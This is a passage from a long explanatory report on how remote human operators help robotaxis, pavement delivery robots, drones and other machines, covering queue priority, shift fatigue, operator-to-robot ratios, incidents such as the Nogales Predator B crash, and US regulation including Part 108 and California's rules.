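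In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither this incident nor the gridlock after the July fireworks is known to have involved a shortage of remote agents. Cars that cannot drive out depend on roadside crews instead.

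### Which vehicle should get help first?

When vehicles have to wait, the order in which operators help them can matter as much as the average wait. A car blocking an ambulance should get help before twenty cars parked at the kerb. But putting some cars first makes the others wait longer, so a company still needs enough operators to clear the queue.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, propose using an AI model to rank vehicles by urgency. Each vehicle sends a message that lists the nearby lanes, the objects it has detected and the path it plans to take. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the camera images. The model describes the scene, assesses the plan and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. The description should also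 help the operator understand the scene faster, which would shorten the interaction time in the fan-out formula.

To test FleetAgent, Peng and colleagues replaced some of the human drivers' paths in recorded drives with unsuitable ones, such as accelerating towards the car in front. Another AI model drafted the correct urgency scores, and people checked them. A score counted as wrong if it underestimated the urgency at all or overestimated it by more than two points. FleetAgent was wrong in 12.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% to 16.1% for the general-purpose models.

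This is a modest improvement, and the single error rate doesn't show how often the model gives a low score to a vehicle in real danger, which is what a control centre most needs to know. The model also relies only on what the vehicle has detected, so it could give a low score when the vehicle has missed a pedestrian. Peng and colleagues did not test the system with operators or a working fleet.

The scale would need to change to handle a night like the one in San Francisco. A Waymo stopped in front of an ambulance is arguably "safe but inefficient", which earns a 5. A useful ranking would have to include the harm a stopped vehicle does to other people, which requires information from outside the vehicle, such as the routes of fire engines and calls from dispatchers.

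The order in which an operator helps vehicles also matters when robotaxis block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre at Stanford University, some of the Waymos in December were stuck behind other Waymos. Helping the car at the back first achieves nothing until the one at the front has moved. Software that treats every request separately would not account for this, so somebody has to look at the whole street.

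### Centres, shifts and fatigue

Companies with more than one control centre can move work between them. Waymo has four, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and its system automatically reassigns requests if one fails. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can call in more, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Reducing the number of robotaxis works even when no more operators are available, provided the company does it before the cars are stuck.

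Waymo's agents need a certificate for each type of request, so the 70 on duty may not all be able to answer a given question. This is a sensible safety rule, but during a surge some agents could be idle while cars wait for agents with the right certificate.

Operators also need breaks, and they may work more slowly and less accurately when they are tired. Four of the seven companies described their shifts to Markey.

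| Company | Working time | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Shifts of about nine hours, some overnight | Agents can log out when they are tired |

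Breaks increase the number of people a company needs. At May Mobility, operators spend about 84% of their time on site at their desks, so keeping ten desks occupied takes about twelve people. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest and include nights. Interiano writes that the company trains its specialists to manage fatigue and doesn't punish them for reporting it, but he gives no data on how well they perform in the last hours of a shift.

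Waymo's arrangement is the most flexible because the system passes an agent's tasks to others as soon as the agent logs out. This works well on a normal day, but in a long surge many agents may need a rest at the same time, and each one who takes it leaves more work for the others. Overlapping shifts help a little. Waymo's examples overlap by an hour, so a company could keep the outgoing shift on for a while, but then its most tired agents would answer some of the hardest questions.

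How companies judge their operators may also affect the answers operators give. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification until retrained. Motional measures how long operators take to connect and to resolve a request. Speed matters because a slow answer can leave a car blocking a junction, but an operator with a long queue and a timer has a reason to answer before understanding the scene. A wrong answer about a school bus is worse than a correct one that takes ten seconds longer.

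## How are delivery robots and other ground robots helped remotely?

Remote operators help pavement delivery robots across difficult junctions, round obstacles and out of places where they are stuck. They often do this by driving the robot, which is less dangerous than driving a car remotely because the robot is light and usually moves at little more than walking pace. The robot can also usually stop safely, though not on a kerb ramp or a railway line. The companies claim their robots need much less help than they used to, but they don't publish how often operators step in.

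### What changes on a pavement

Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles delivery company, said its robots' top speed was about 5 mph, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. At that speed, a robot moves about 0.7 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, compared with 4.2 metres for a car at 50 km/h. Coco's latest model can reach 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes, according to Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*. That is faster than the 10 mph at which Tesla lets its operators drive a car, although a delivery robot would do far less damage.

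When a delivery robot stops on a wide pavement, it mostly just delays an order. On a narrow pavement, pedestrians can step round it, but a wheelchair user may not be able to. Stopping on a kerb ramp is worse, because the robot could leave a wheelchair user who has just crossed waiting in the road. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US investors, lists blocked paths and kerb ramps among the company's business risks. It adds that incidents involving delivery robots and disabled people have led some places to ban or restrict the robots.

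Several robots can also block a pavement together. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots in her way. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that an error made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. One operator would have had to move them apart in the right order, as with robotaxis that block each other.

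Crossing a road is the hardest routine task, partly because the robot is so slow. At 4 mph, a robot takes between five and six seconds to cross a road 10 metres wide, and a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 80 metres in that time. The operator therefore needs a clear view a long way up the road, but a camera at knee or waist height may show only the side of a parked car whose bonnet a standing adult could see over.

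### How Starship, Serve and Coco divide the work

Starship, whose robots deliver groceries and hot food, used to rely heavily on people at crossings. *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (MIT Technology Review, January 2018) reported that Starship's robots could cross a road by themselves only half the time. Kristjan Korjus of Starship said the company employed 100 remote operators.

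Starship now maps the crossing points before it starts work in an area, and its robots assess the traffic before they cross. "If in doubt, the robot will not cross," according to the company's *Who we are*. This rule is sensible because the robot can wait at the kerb, but if it stays in doubt for long enough, it needs either a person to tell it whether to cross or another route.

Serve Robotics, which had more than 2,000 delivery robots at the end of 2025, streams video from them to remote supervisors. According to its annual report, supervisors help with, for example, junctions and conditions that a robot cannot navigate. The robots cross only at controlled junctions, while the pedestrian signal shows "walk". Serve uses a form of shared control in which a robot is designed to override a supervisor's command and stop if the supervisor accidentally steers it towards a collision.

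Remote operators can't recharge a flat battery, repair a wheel or lift a robot that has tipped over. Serve sends a nearby employee when a robot is damaged or too low on battery to get home. It also pays outside companies, including centres outside the United States, to do some of its remote piloting.

Coco began with remote driving and added automation later. Zach Rash, its chief executive, told Auto Futures that this let the company make deliveries straight away while using the growing fleet to train its software. In April 2025, *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) described pilots who watched the camera feeds and took control in unpredictable places such as busy junctions and construction zones.

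In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) presented its new robot, Coco 2, as a shift from human guidance to "full autonomy". The announcement describes a new product and doesn't show that people have stopped driving the company's robots. Less than a month later, a Coco robot went through a bus shelter in Chicago because of an operator's decision. Coco has not said which model it was.

Delivery robots also depend on people who help them in person. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports on fieldwork with a delivery service where field operators followed the robots along their routes, although the robots appeared to travel unaided. One operator described setting the robots up in the morning and manually driving them to where they waited for orders. Restaurant staff had to carry food outside, load it and confirm the delivery in a separate app. A company can therefore reduce its remote workforce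 without reducing the total human work by the same amount.

### How many robots does each operator have?

None of the three companies says in its public descriptions how many robots each operator currently handles. Serve writes only that one supervisor can oversee "multiple deliveries simultaneously". In an interview by Asplund, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Rash gave a goal of ten robots per operator. He said Coco would be able to reach it without delaying deliveries as the software improved. Coco had about 1,000 robots at the time.

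The best estimate that looks independent is weak. *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* (Jaimin, 2026), a blog post, cites unnamed researchers who interviewed people in the industry and put the typical ratio at one operator for about three robots, and the most advanced at about one for seven. By the fan-out formula, an operator who was always busy would be helping each robot a third of the time with three robots and a seventh of the time with seven.

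These ratios make a large difference to the cost. Jaimin reports that Serve had 812 robots delivering on an average day in early 2026. If they all worked at the same time, Serve would need about 270 operators on duty at three robots each, or 116 at seven. Serve's actual ratio could be better or worse than either.

The companies' success figures don't show how often operators intervene. Serve Robotics reported on an earnings call that it completed 99.8% of deliveries, but a delivery counts as complete even if an operator had to drive the robot across every junction. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* also criticizes Serve for publishing its completion rate without its intervention rate.

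Starship's *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* describes the company's robots as "99% autonomous" and reports that they make 125,000 road crossings a day. The 99% sounds close to an intervention rate, but it could refer to crossings or to time, among other things. If operators help with 1% of crossings for a minute each, the whole fleet needs about 21 hours of operators' time a day. If they instead help for 1% of the time the robots are out, a fleet of 3,000 robots working ten hours a day needs 300 hours.

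Even the second figure would be a big improvement on 2018. If Starship's robots still needed help with half of their crossings, operators would have to handle 62,500 crossings a day. Each operator therefore very likely supports many more robots now than in 2018. How many more is unknown, and almost all the evidence for the improvement comes from the company.

Rash also explained why a company can't simply assign more robots to each operator. If one of ten robots stalls and the others each lose five minutes, he said, customers will want refunds. The other robots lose time only if they need the same operator during those five minutes. If each of the other nine needs help once every half hour on average, at unrelated times, there is a 78% chance that at least one will need help before the operator is free. If each needs help once every five hours, the chance falls to 14%.

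Coco's software reduces idle time by moving free operators between orders, and even between countries. But an operator who has just been helping a robot in Los Angeles may know little about the street in Helsinki where the next one has stopped.

### A robot on the railway line

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco robot stopped on a railway crossing in Miami, and a passenger train destroyed it. A witness, Guillermo Dapelo, estimated that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes. According to Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026), he said that a delivery driver had contacted Coco to give the robot's position, and that the train arrived within minutes.

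Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, blamed a rare hardware failure and said that "human safety pilots" monitored the robots in real time. If a pilot was watching this one, they should have had time to notice that it had stopped on the tracks. However, it is not publicly known when a pilot noticed, whether anyone tried to move the robot or whether Coco warned the railway. The driver's call doesn't show that the pilot had missed the problem, since the driver couldn't have known what Coco already knew.

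The failure may have left the pilot unable to move the robot. In that case, the pilot could best have helped by calling the railway, and then someone nearby who could safely help. A company whose robots cross railway lines needs to have the railway's number ready, because a robot that stops on the tracks is not in a safe state, even with better cameras or a faster link.

Stopping also caused trouble at a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, in June 2026. DoorDash's robot, Dot, drove into the scene despite officers' warnings to turn back. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove it. DoorDash said Dot had "stopped and waited safely", which may fairly describe how the episode ended but doesn't explain why the robot entered. The report doesn't mention a remote operator, so it is unclear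 whether one was watching or could have turned Dot round.

### An operator and a sheet of glass

The Chicago bus shelter crash is better evidence of an operator's mistake, because Coco, the robot's company, admitted the mistake. On 24 March 2026, the robot broke a glass panel of the shelter, on the city's North Side. Coco first called the crash a "rare, isolated event". Hansen later gave a fuller explanation in *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article republished by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania.

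According to Hansen, dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect. A remote operator decided to take the robot through the shelter to get round one of its posts. Hansen said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction" and attributed it to the conditions and the operator's judgement.

The operator chose a bad route, but it is less clear how obvious that was on the screen. If the video showed an open gap beside the post, the operator may have had no visible reason to stop. Coco has not published the video, the delay on the link or the robot's obstacle-detection readings. But the operator might have known from the shelter's shape that it probably had glass sides, and companies employ people for that kind of knowledge.

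Two days earlier, a robot from Serve had smashed the glass of another bus shelter in the city. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that three internal sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. He did not blame an operator. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports that nobody was hurt and that Serve promised to pay for the repair.

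The two crashes show a weakness in letting a robot override its operator. Automatic braking can stop an operator from driving into a visible wall, but not into glass that neither the operator nor the robot has detected. Adding a sensor helps only if it works in conditions where the others fail. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the university, is working on an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, since sound doesn't pass through it as light does. Ultrasonic sensors may not be enough by themselves, because Serve already lists them among its robots' equipment.

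Coco responded by giving its operators more training and telling them never to take a robot through a bus shelter, even if the way looks clear. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. Serve's fix seems more dependable because it doesn't rely on an operator remembering a rule. Coco could also use software, by marking shelters on its maps as closed to robots, which would protect against errors by the operator or the robot.

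### Hospitals, fields and mines

On private ground, the owner can decide who is nearby and what happens when a machine stops. Serve also runs hospital robots called Moxi, which carry medicines, laboratory samples and supplies. They use lifts and open secured doors with badge readers. Hospital corridors are crowded, and a robot blocking one could delay a patient on a trolley. But the hospital can train its staff to move a stopped robot, whereas a delivery company can't train everyone who uses a pavement.

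Remote help is even simpler in a field. If a driverless tractor detects an unfamiliar shape in the crop and stops, it could send the farmer a few sharp pictures with the shape marked and its distance shown. The farmer could clear the tractor to continue, send it round the shape or keep it where it is until someone has walked over to look. Still pictures would often be enough, because the tractor isn't in anybody's way and the farmer can take ten minutes to answer.

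The farmer's answer could still be wrong, because a calf lying in tall wheat may look much like a shadow in a picture. A tractor is heavy enough to kill, so "Continue" should let it pass only that one shape, and it should stop again if the shape moves or something else appears. If the picture leaves any doubt, the tractor should wait.

A mine can keep people on foot away from the roads its driverless trucks use, which removes the hazard that operators of pavement robots worry about most. A stopped truck may still hold up every truck behind it, but the mine can decide in advance how to weigh that delay against the risk of an operator giving a wrong answer. It can also close the road while the operator works out what has happened, whereas a delivery company has no authority to close a street.

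### Does being called on request work as well as watching?

*Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators' attention, distinguishes operators who monitor camera feeds continuously from those who respond to alerts. Continuous monitoring takes more mental effort as the number of robots grows, while an operator who responds to an alert starts without having followed what the robot was doing.

The clearest evidence in favour of robots requesting help concerns when they ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learned through trial and error, using reinforcement learning, when to alert its operator while exploring. The robot took into account how well it was progressing alone and whether earlier help had been useful. In simulated and real-world user studies, the learned policy improved exploration while sending fewer alerts and reducing the operator's workload.

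So a robot can interrupt its operator less often without performing worse, provided it chooses the interruptions well. But the study leaves cases where several robots compete for one operator to future work. Delivery companies care about these cases because an operator with ten robots may be busy at the best moment to help one of them.

Other research, by Wang and colleagues, found that switching between tasks increased errors and delays, as cited in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, 2022) cites earlier findings that operators contribute to more than half of robot failures, and that teams perform worse once an operator has too many robots. "Contribute to" is vague, and the figure would be high in any system where people handle the difficult cases.

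Robinson's study compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous ones in 16 real-world search-and-rescue missions. Unlike pavement delivery robots, these robots explored unfamiliar ground, so an operator could help by deciding where to search. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, operators were valuable when they redirected robots to cover the area better or guided them over difficult terrain. But these operators were all experts, so newly trained delivery operators might add less.

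Adding operators may not help, because people who share a group of robots can lose track of what is happening even while on duty. For this reason, *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) examined engagement, awareness, trust and the balance of work among 28 people working with eight real robots. The operators could give commands about the environment or to individual robots. A control centre that passes robots from one operator to another faces a similar risk, as each operator may assume that somebody else has noticed a stopped robot.

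These findings don't show whether an operator who is called only when a pavement robot needs help does as well as one who watches it throughout. A fair test would send the same robots along the same streets under both arrangements, with each operator responsible for several robots. It would record how often robots block ramps and how often operators give wrong answers, as well as delivery times. Operators would also need to work full shifts, because boredom would make those who watch continuously perform worse.

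Until someone runs that test, slow robots have one clear advantage over cars, which is that they can give an operator time to prepare within a short distance. A robot moving at 4 mph travels about 52 metres in 29 seconds, the shorter of the two times that operators needed in Scholtz's off-road trials. If its map marks a difficult crossing, it can call an operator 52 metres before the kerb, and the operator can be ready when it arrives. A car at 50 km/h would have to call about 400 metres ahead. Early calls work for crossings because their locations are known in advance, but they can't help with a surprise such as a wheel breaking on a railway line.

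## How do remote pilots take over drones?

Remote pilots of delivery drones usually take over by sending a short command, such as hold, turn back or land, and the drone's software does the flying. The drone can't park while the pilot works out what is wrong, and if the link fails, it has to fly without the pilot's help. Taking control can also be dangerous. In 2006, a pilot in Arizona unknowingly shut off a large drone's fuel while moving control of it from one desk to another.

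### Why a drone can't stop and wait

A robotaxi that meets something confusing can stop, which gives its operator time to study the street. A fixed-wing drone needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, so it can only wait by flying in circles. A drone with rotors can hover, but hovering uses a lot of power, and if it hovers too long it may not have enough charge left to get home.

| Fallback | What the drone does | What it needs |
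|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circles or hovers near its present position | Spare fuel or charge, and no other aircraft nearby |
| Return | Flies back to its base | Enough power for the whole way, and safe weather along it |
| Divert | Flies to a different landing place | A suitable site within reach |
| Land | Comes down where it is | Clear ground underneath |
| Parachute | Stops flying and drifts down | Enough height for the parachute to open |

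None of these is always safe. Returning is a poor choice if the drone's battery is failing, and so is holding if a helicopter is heading towards the drone.

The pilot usually can't see the drone directly. In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), it is too far away or hidden by buildings or hills, so the pilot depends on the data it sends.

When a drone stops receiving commands from the ground, it follows a lost-link procedure, a set of preprogrammed actions. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the procedure on the Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan that US Customs and Border Protection flew along the Mexican border. The aircraft normally turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds, skipping this step if it was already near or above a preset altitude. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away. Once it had reached that point and the preset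 altitude, or after 30 minutes, it followed a stored route until the link came back.

If the link never came back, the Predator B could not land and would fly the route until it ran out of fuel and crashed. The contractor who planned the routes and the agency that checked them relied on a satellite-image website to see whether the routes passed over populated areas, and some of its pictures were one to three years old. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB asked the agency to plan routes that lead to a safe place to crash.

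### What can a delivery pilot do?

Pilots at Wing, Alphabet's drone company, oversee many flights at once from offices. Blanks writes in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that they monitor the drones' progress, the weather, other air traffic and system health, and respond to alerts. Software plans and flies each route, and the pilots have no joystick or live camera feed. Staff in the delivery area deal with physical problems, such as a drone sitting badly on its charging pad.

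Unlike Waymo's agents, who wait for requests, these pilots keep watch, mostly for things that affect many drones at once, such as strong wind or an approaching aircraft. They can respond by pausing the whole service, and don't need to interpret a camera image of an unfamiliar street first.

Standard US rules for small drones require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight and to fly only one at a time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants exceptions. Its 2025 *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing allows one pilot to take charge of several drones at once.

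UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone business, uses the Matternet M2 drone. According to an FAA document on the company's exemption from the usual rules, the pilot can override the automation with four commands: Hold, Reverse Course, Resume and Emergency Land. None of them lets the pilot set a heading or control the motors directly. The M2 also detects automatically when it can no longer fly safely. Its parachute system has its own battery, so if the main power fails, the parachute can still open and the drone can still send flight data.

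*Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones*, by the drone delivery company Zipline, describes pilots who can override a drone's flight path because of bad weather or an unexpected aircraft. When it was written, about a dozen people at a centre in North Carolina monitored flights in Utah and Arkansas, and the company's newer P2 system was still planned for 2024. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reports that the FAA's 2023 approval came with 95 conditions, one of which requires pilots to steer the drone well clear of other aircraft. A pilot could meet this condition by sending the drone a new route instead of flying it by hand.

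Delay matters little for these simple commands, as with advice to a car. Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h meets a helicopter head-on at 200 km/h. If the pilot takes ten seconds to notice, the gap between them shrinks by about 830 metres. Half a second of delay on the link adds about 40 metres. A better alert would therefore help much more than a faster network, and software that avoids the helicopter without waiting for the pilot would help most.

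A pilot who has only four commands can't rescue a drone whose navigation has failed. But a pilot who took over by hand would have to fly an aircraft they had not been following, on a delayed link and perhaps without a camera picture. Over a town, a parachute is probably better than manual control.

### Can one pilot watch 90 drones?

Wing and Oregon State University tested how Wing's pilots coped with more drones than usual. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from six trained pilots, who supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas-Fort Worth. Each pilot completed two one-hour trials, the first with about 30 drones in the air and the second with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96.

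Each hour included quiet periods and three events. One crewed aircraft approached, then two approached within a few minutes of each other, and finally the weather became too bad to fly. The pilots had to watch the approaching aircraft and pause the service when the weather changed. Adams and colleagues estimated the pilots' workload from their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and arm muscles, and tested their situation awareness with questions.

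Before the trials, the researchers had predicted the workload with a model in which each extra drone adds less work than the one before:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here n is the number of drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, and r, set at 0.5, controls how fast the workload grows. By this formula, going from 30 drones to 90 raises the monitoring workload by only about 20%. But with the other tasks added, the model predicted overload in every condition. The predicted scores averaged 78 for the smaller numbers of drones and 92 for the larger, and a score of 60 or more counts as overload. The pilots' measured workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between conditions.

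Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That is too strong for a study of six people. All six did the trial with more drones second, so practice could have hidden some of the extra effort. The awareness questions were also fairly easy, because two of the three were about whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change soon, and the right answer was usually "No".

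The weather event is more worrying because some pilots took a while to notice the new report, although the researchers had told them roughly when to expect it. A few had still not paused the service when they answered questions about the report, more than two minutes after it appeared. The researchers could not alter the live tools that pilots normally use, so they showed the report as plain text on a slide, and a real change might be easier to spot. Still, the delay suggests that pilots need an alarm even when their workload is normal, and adding one would be an easy remedy.

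The study supports the idea that one pilot can watch dozens of reliable drones on an ordinary day, but it did not test takeovers. No single drone needed rescuing, and the pilots did not have to return to one after an interruption or command it over a delayed link. In the fan-out formula, these drones would have a very long neglect time, but one pilot could still have to help several at once if a storm or software fault affected them all.

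### The crash near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B was patrolling the border near Nogales, Arizona. Its pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat in a ground station at an army airfield. The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

One lever had a different function on each console. On the console used to fly the aircraft, the forward position kept the engine's fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the iris, and people usually left it in the middle, which locked the iris.

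The consoles had locked up 16 times since December 2005, according to a log. The flight had left late because the first console could not connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped processor cards between the two consoles, which seemed to fix the problem.

The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. He decided to move control to the second console, and the agent left the room.

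The checklist for this situation required the pilot to match the levers on the second console to those on the first, with a pilot in each seat ready to switch back. The pilot told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. The technician should have acted as co-pilot for the transfer but did not. The lever on the second console was still in the middle, so the fuel valve closed when that console took control. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from recorded data.

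| Time after the transfer | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The data shows the lever in the "stop" position |
| 4 seconds | An engine-out warning appears |
| 18 seconds | The camera picture is lost |
| 51 seconds | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up, then down |
| 1 minute 14 seconds | The aircraft starts a left turn |
| 2 minutes 6 seconds | All data and video are lost |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had been lost. The upper display on the second console wasn't showing engine data, because camera operators didn't need it. The lower display showed the warning among several others, which were not sorted by urgency.

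The pilot and technician thought the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft start its lost-link procedure, expecting it to climb to 15,000 feet and circle until they could reconnect. The aircraft started the procedure but had no engine power to climb. To save its battery, it had also shut down its satellite link and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers its height. It descended until the terrain blocked the radio signal.

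The pilot's instructor had been in a building across the airfield, although the agency had approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor in the room. The pilot phoned him during the emergency. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the levers on the console were in the wrong positions, but by then he could not regain contact. The aircraft hit the ground at about 3:50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

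According to the NTSB's recommendation letter, the second console had not frozen, and the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure. Switching off the transmitter removed that chance. The lost-link procedure protects an aircraft that is flying normally but can't receive its pilot's commands, so it was the wrong remedy for one that could still receive them but had no engine power.

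The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, poor maintenance and weak oversight by the agency as contributing factors. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed that he had not completed the lessons on handing over control, on the ground or in the air.

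### Controls must match before control moves

Moving control from one console to another should not change what the aircraft is doing, so every lever and setting on the new console must match the aircraft's current state before the transfer. For example, if the engine is running, the new console must be set to keep it running.

A checklist can enforce this only if someone remembers to use it under pressure. The design had already caused trouble in July 2004, when the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone stopped after its crew switched positions. The crew managed to restart it. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB learned of a proposal to block a transfer if the levers on the two consoles were set differently, but it had not received enough detail to judge whether the change would work.

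Blocking the transfer is much safer than relying on memory, but if the first console has frozen, its levers may no longer reflect what the aircraft is doing. Software should therefore compare the new console with the aircraft's own latest data. If that data is missing too, the pilot needs a way to force the transfer, with the dangerous mismatches shown clearly. A remote driving desk for cars needs a similar check, since its steering wheel could be turned to one side when an operator takes over.

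Command buttons largely avoid the Nogales error, because "Hold" has no position to be left in. But a pilot who takes over a shift still has to know what the previous pilot intended. If a drone is holding because of a helicopter, a new pilot who thinks it was holding for weather that has since cleared might press "Resume" and send it towards the helicopter. The screen should therefore show why each drone is holding.

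Stored settings can also be out of date. At Nogales, the pilot who prepared the flight had set a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, below the 14,000 to 16,000 feet where the aircraft had permission to fly. The NTSB found that a pilot had left this setting unchanged as the aircraft moved into areas that required a higher altitude. Even with a working engine, the aircraft could have left its protected airspace while following its lost-link procedure correctly.

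### Who would be in charge under Part 108?

In the United States, companies have so far flown drones beyond visual line of sight under a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions", as the drone industry association AUVSI puts it in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. In August 2025, the FAA proposed standing rules, known as Part 108, for deliveries, farming, surveying and several other uses in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Drones would fly at or below 400 feet, from sites with controlled access and in areas the agency had approved, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

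Part 108 would put most of the responsibility on the company rather than on an individual pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all the company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The proposal relies on "simplified user interaction", in which automation flies the drone and people give it high-level commands, much as UPS's pilots do.

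The company would have to train these people and make sure they were qualified and fit for duty. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that some of them would need a security check by the Transportation Security Administration. Dropping the pilot's certificate is reasonable if nobody flies by hand, because a flight coordinator would never use much of what a pilot learns. But it makes the company's training more important. The Nogales pilot held a commercial certificate and had thousands of flying hours, but he lacked practice in moving control between two particular consoles.

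The more contentious part of the proposal is about who gives way. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* explains that, in some circumstances, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. Exceptions would apply around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A small drone is hard to see from a cockpit, so the pilot who would have to yield may not know it is there. The rule also matters to flight coordinators, because the pilots in the Wing study spent more time looking at the display of broadcasting aircraft than at anything else, and an aircraft that doesn't broadcast would not appear on it.

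The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026. On 10 July, it sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the text was not public. A Department of Transportation official said in July that the final version would be very close to the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for issuing the rule, according to AVweb. Until the rule takes effect, companies need waivers and exemptions, and a remote pilot's powers depend on the terms of each approval.

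## What do regulators require of remote operators?

In the United States, no federal standard covers remote assistance for driverless cars, so companies mostly decide who does the work, where, and how much delay is acceptable. California adopted more detailed rules in April 2026. They allow both remote driving and remote assistance, even from abroad, but require more of remote drivers than of remote assistants. Companies must disclose and explain their own delay and staffing figures, but don't have to meet a fixed limit.

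### What the federal government has done

Senator Markey published his findings on remote assistance on 31 March 2026 and urged NHTSA to investigate the industry. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for delay, reporting, and operators' location and qualifications. It is unclear whether he has done so.

Senator Edward J. Markey introduced an earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, in January. It would make NHTSA require companies to report the miles their vehicles drive, their unplanned stoppages and certain injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Data on stoppages could reveal slow or failed remote help, but would miss wrong answers that don't stop the car, such as one that sends it past a school bus.

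NHTSA has set conditions on remote help for one company, Zoox, which operates its robotaxis under a federal demonstration exemption. Zoox says in its letter that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. So the agency can regulate remote operators without a new law, at least where a company needs its permission to put an unusual vehicle on the road.

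### Is remote driving allowed?

California allows remote driving, but only by people who hold a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The adopted text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines remote drivers and remote assistants in much the same way as J3016. An assistant can also alert the vehicle that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition.

The previous rules had one category, the "remote operator", who monitored the vehicle and might also be able to drive it. Separating monitoring from driving makes sense because delay and slow reactions are much more dangerous when a person is driving remotely. A company that uses remote driving must now tell the DMV which tasks it may assign, when remote driving may occur and how it makes trained people available.

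Direct control of a car by a Tesla operator would clearly count as remote driving. But California regulates vehicles on its own roads, so its rules cover a Waymo agent in the Philippines who advises a car in Los Angeles, while they don't appear to cover a Tesla operator in Palo Alto who drives a car in Austin.

California's definitions settle one of the disputed cases described earlier. They exclude selecting waypoints from the driving task, so an operator who only places waypoints is not driving. Like J3016, they leave Koopman's traffic-light example open, because classifying objects is part of the driving task but giving information counts as assistance. It is also unclear whether using Waymo's 2 mph tool counts as driving. If the DMV decided that it did, the agents who used the tool in California would need permits.

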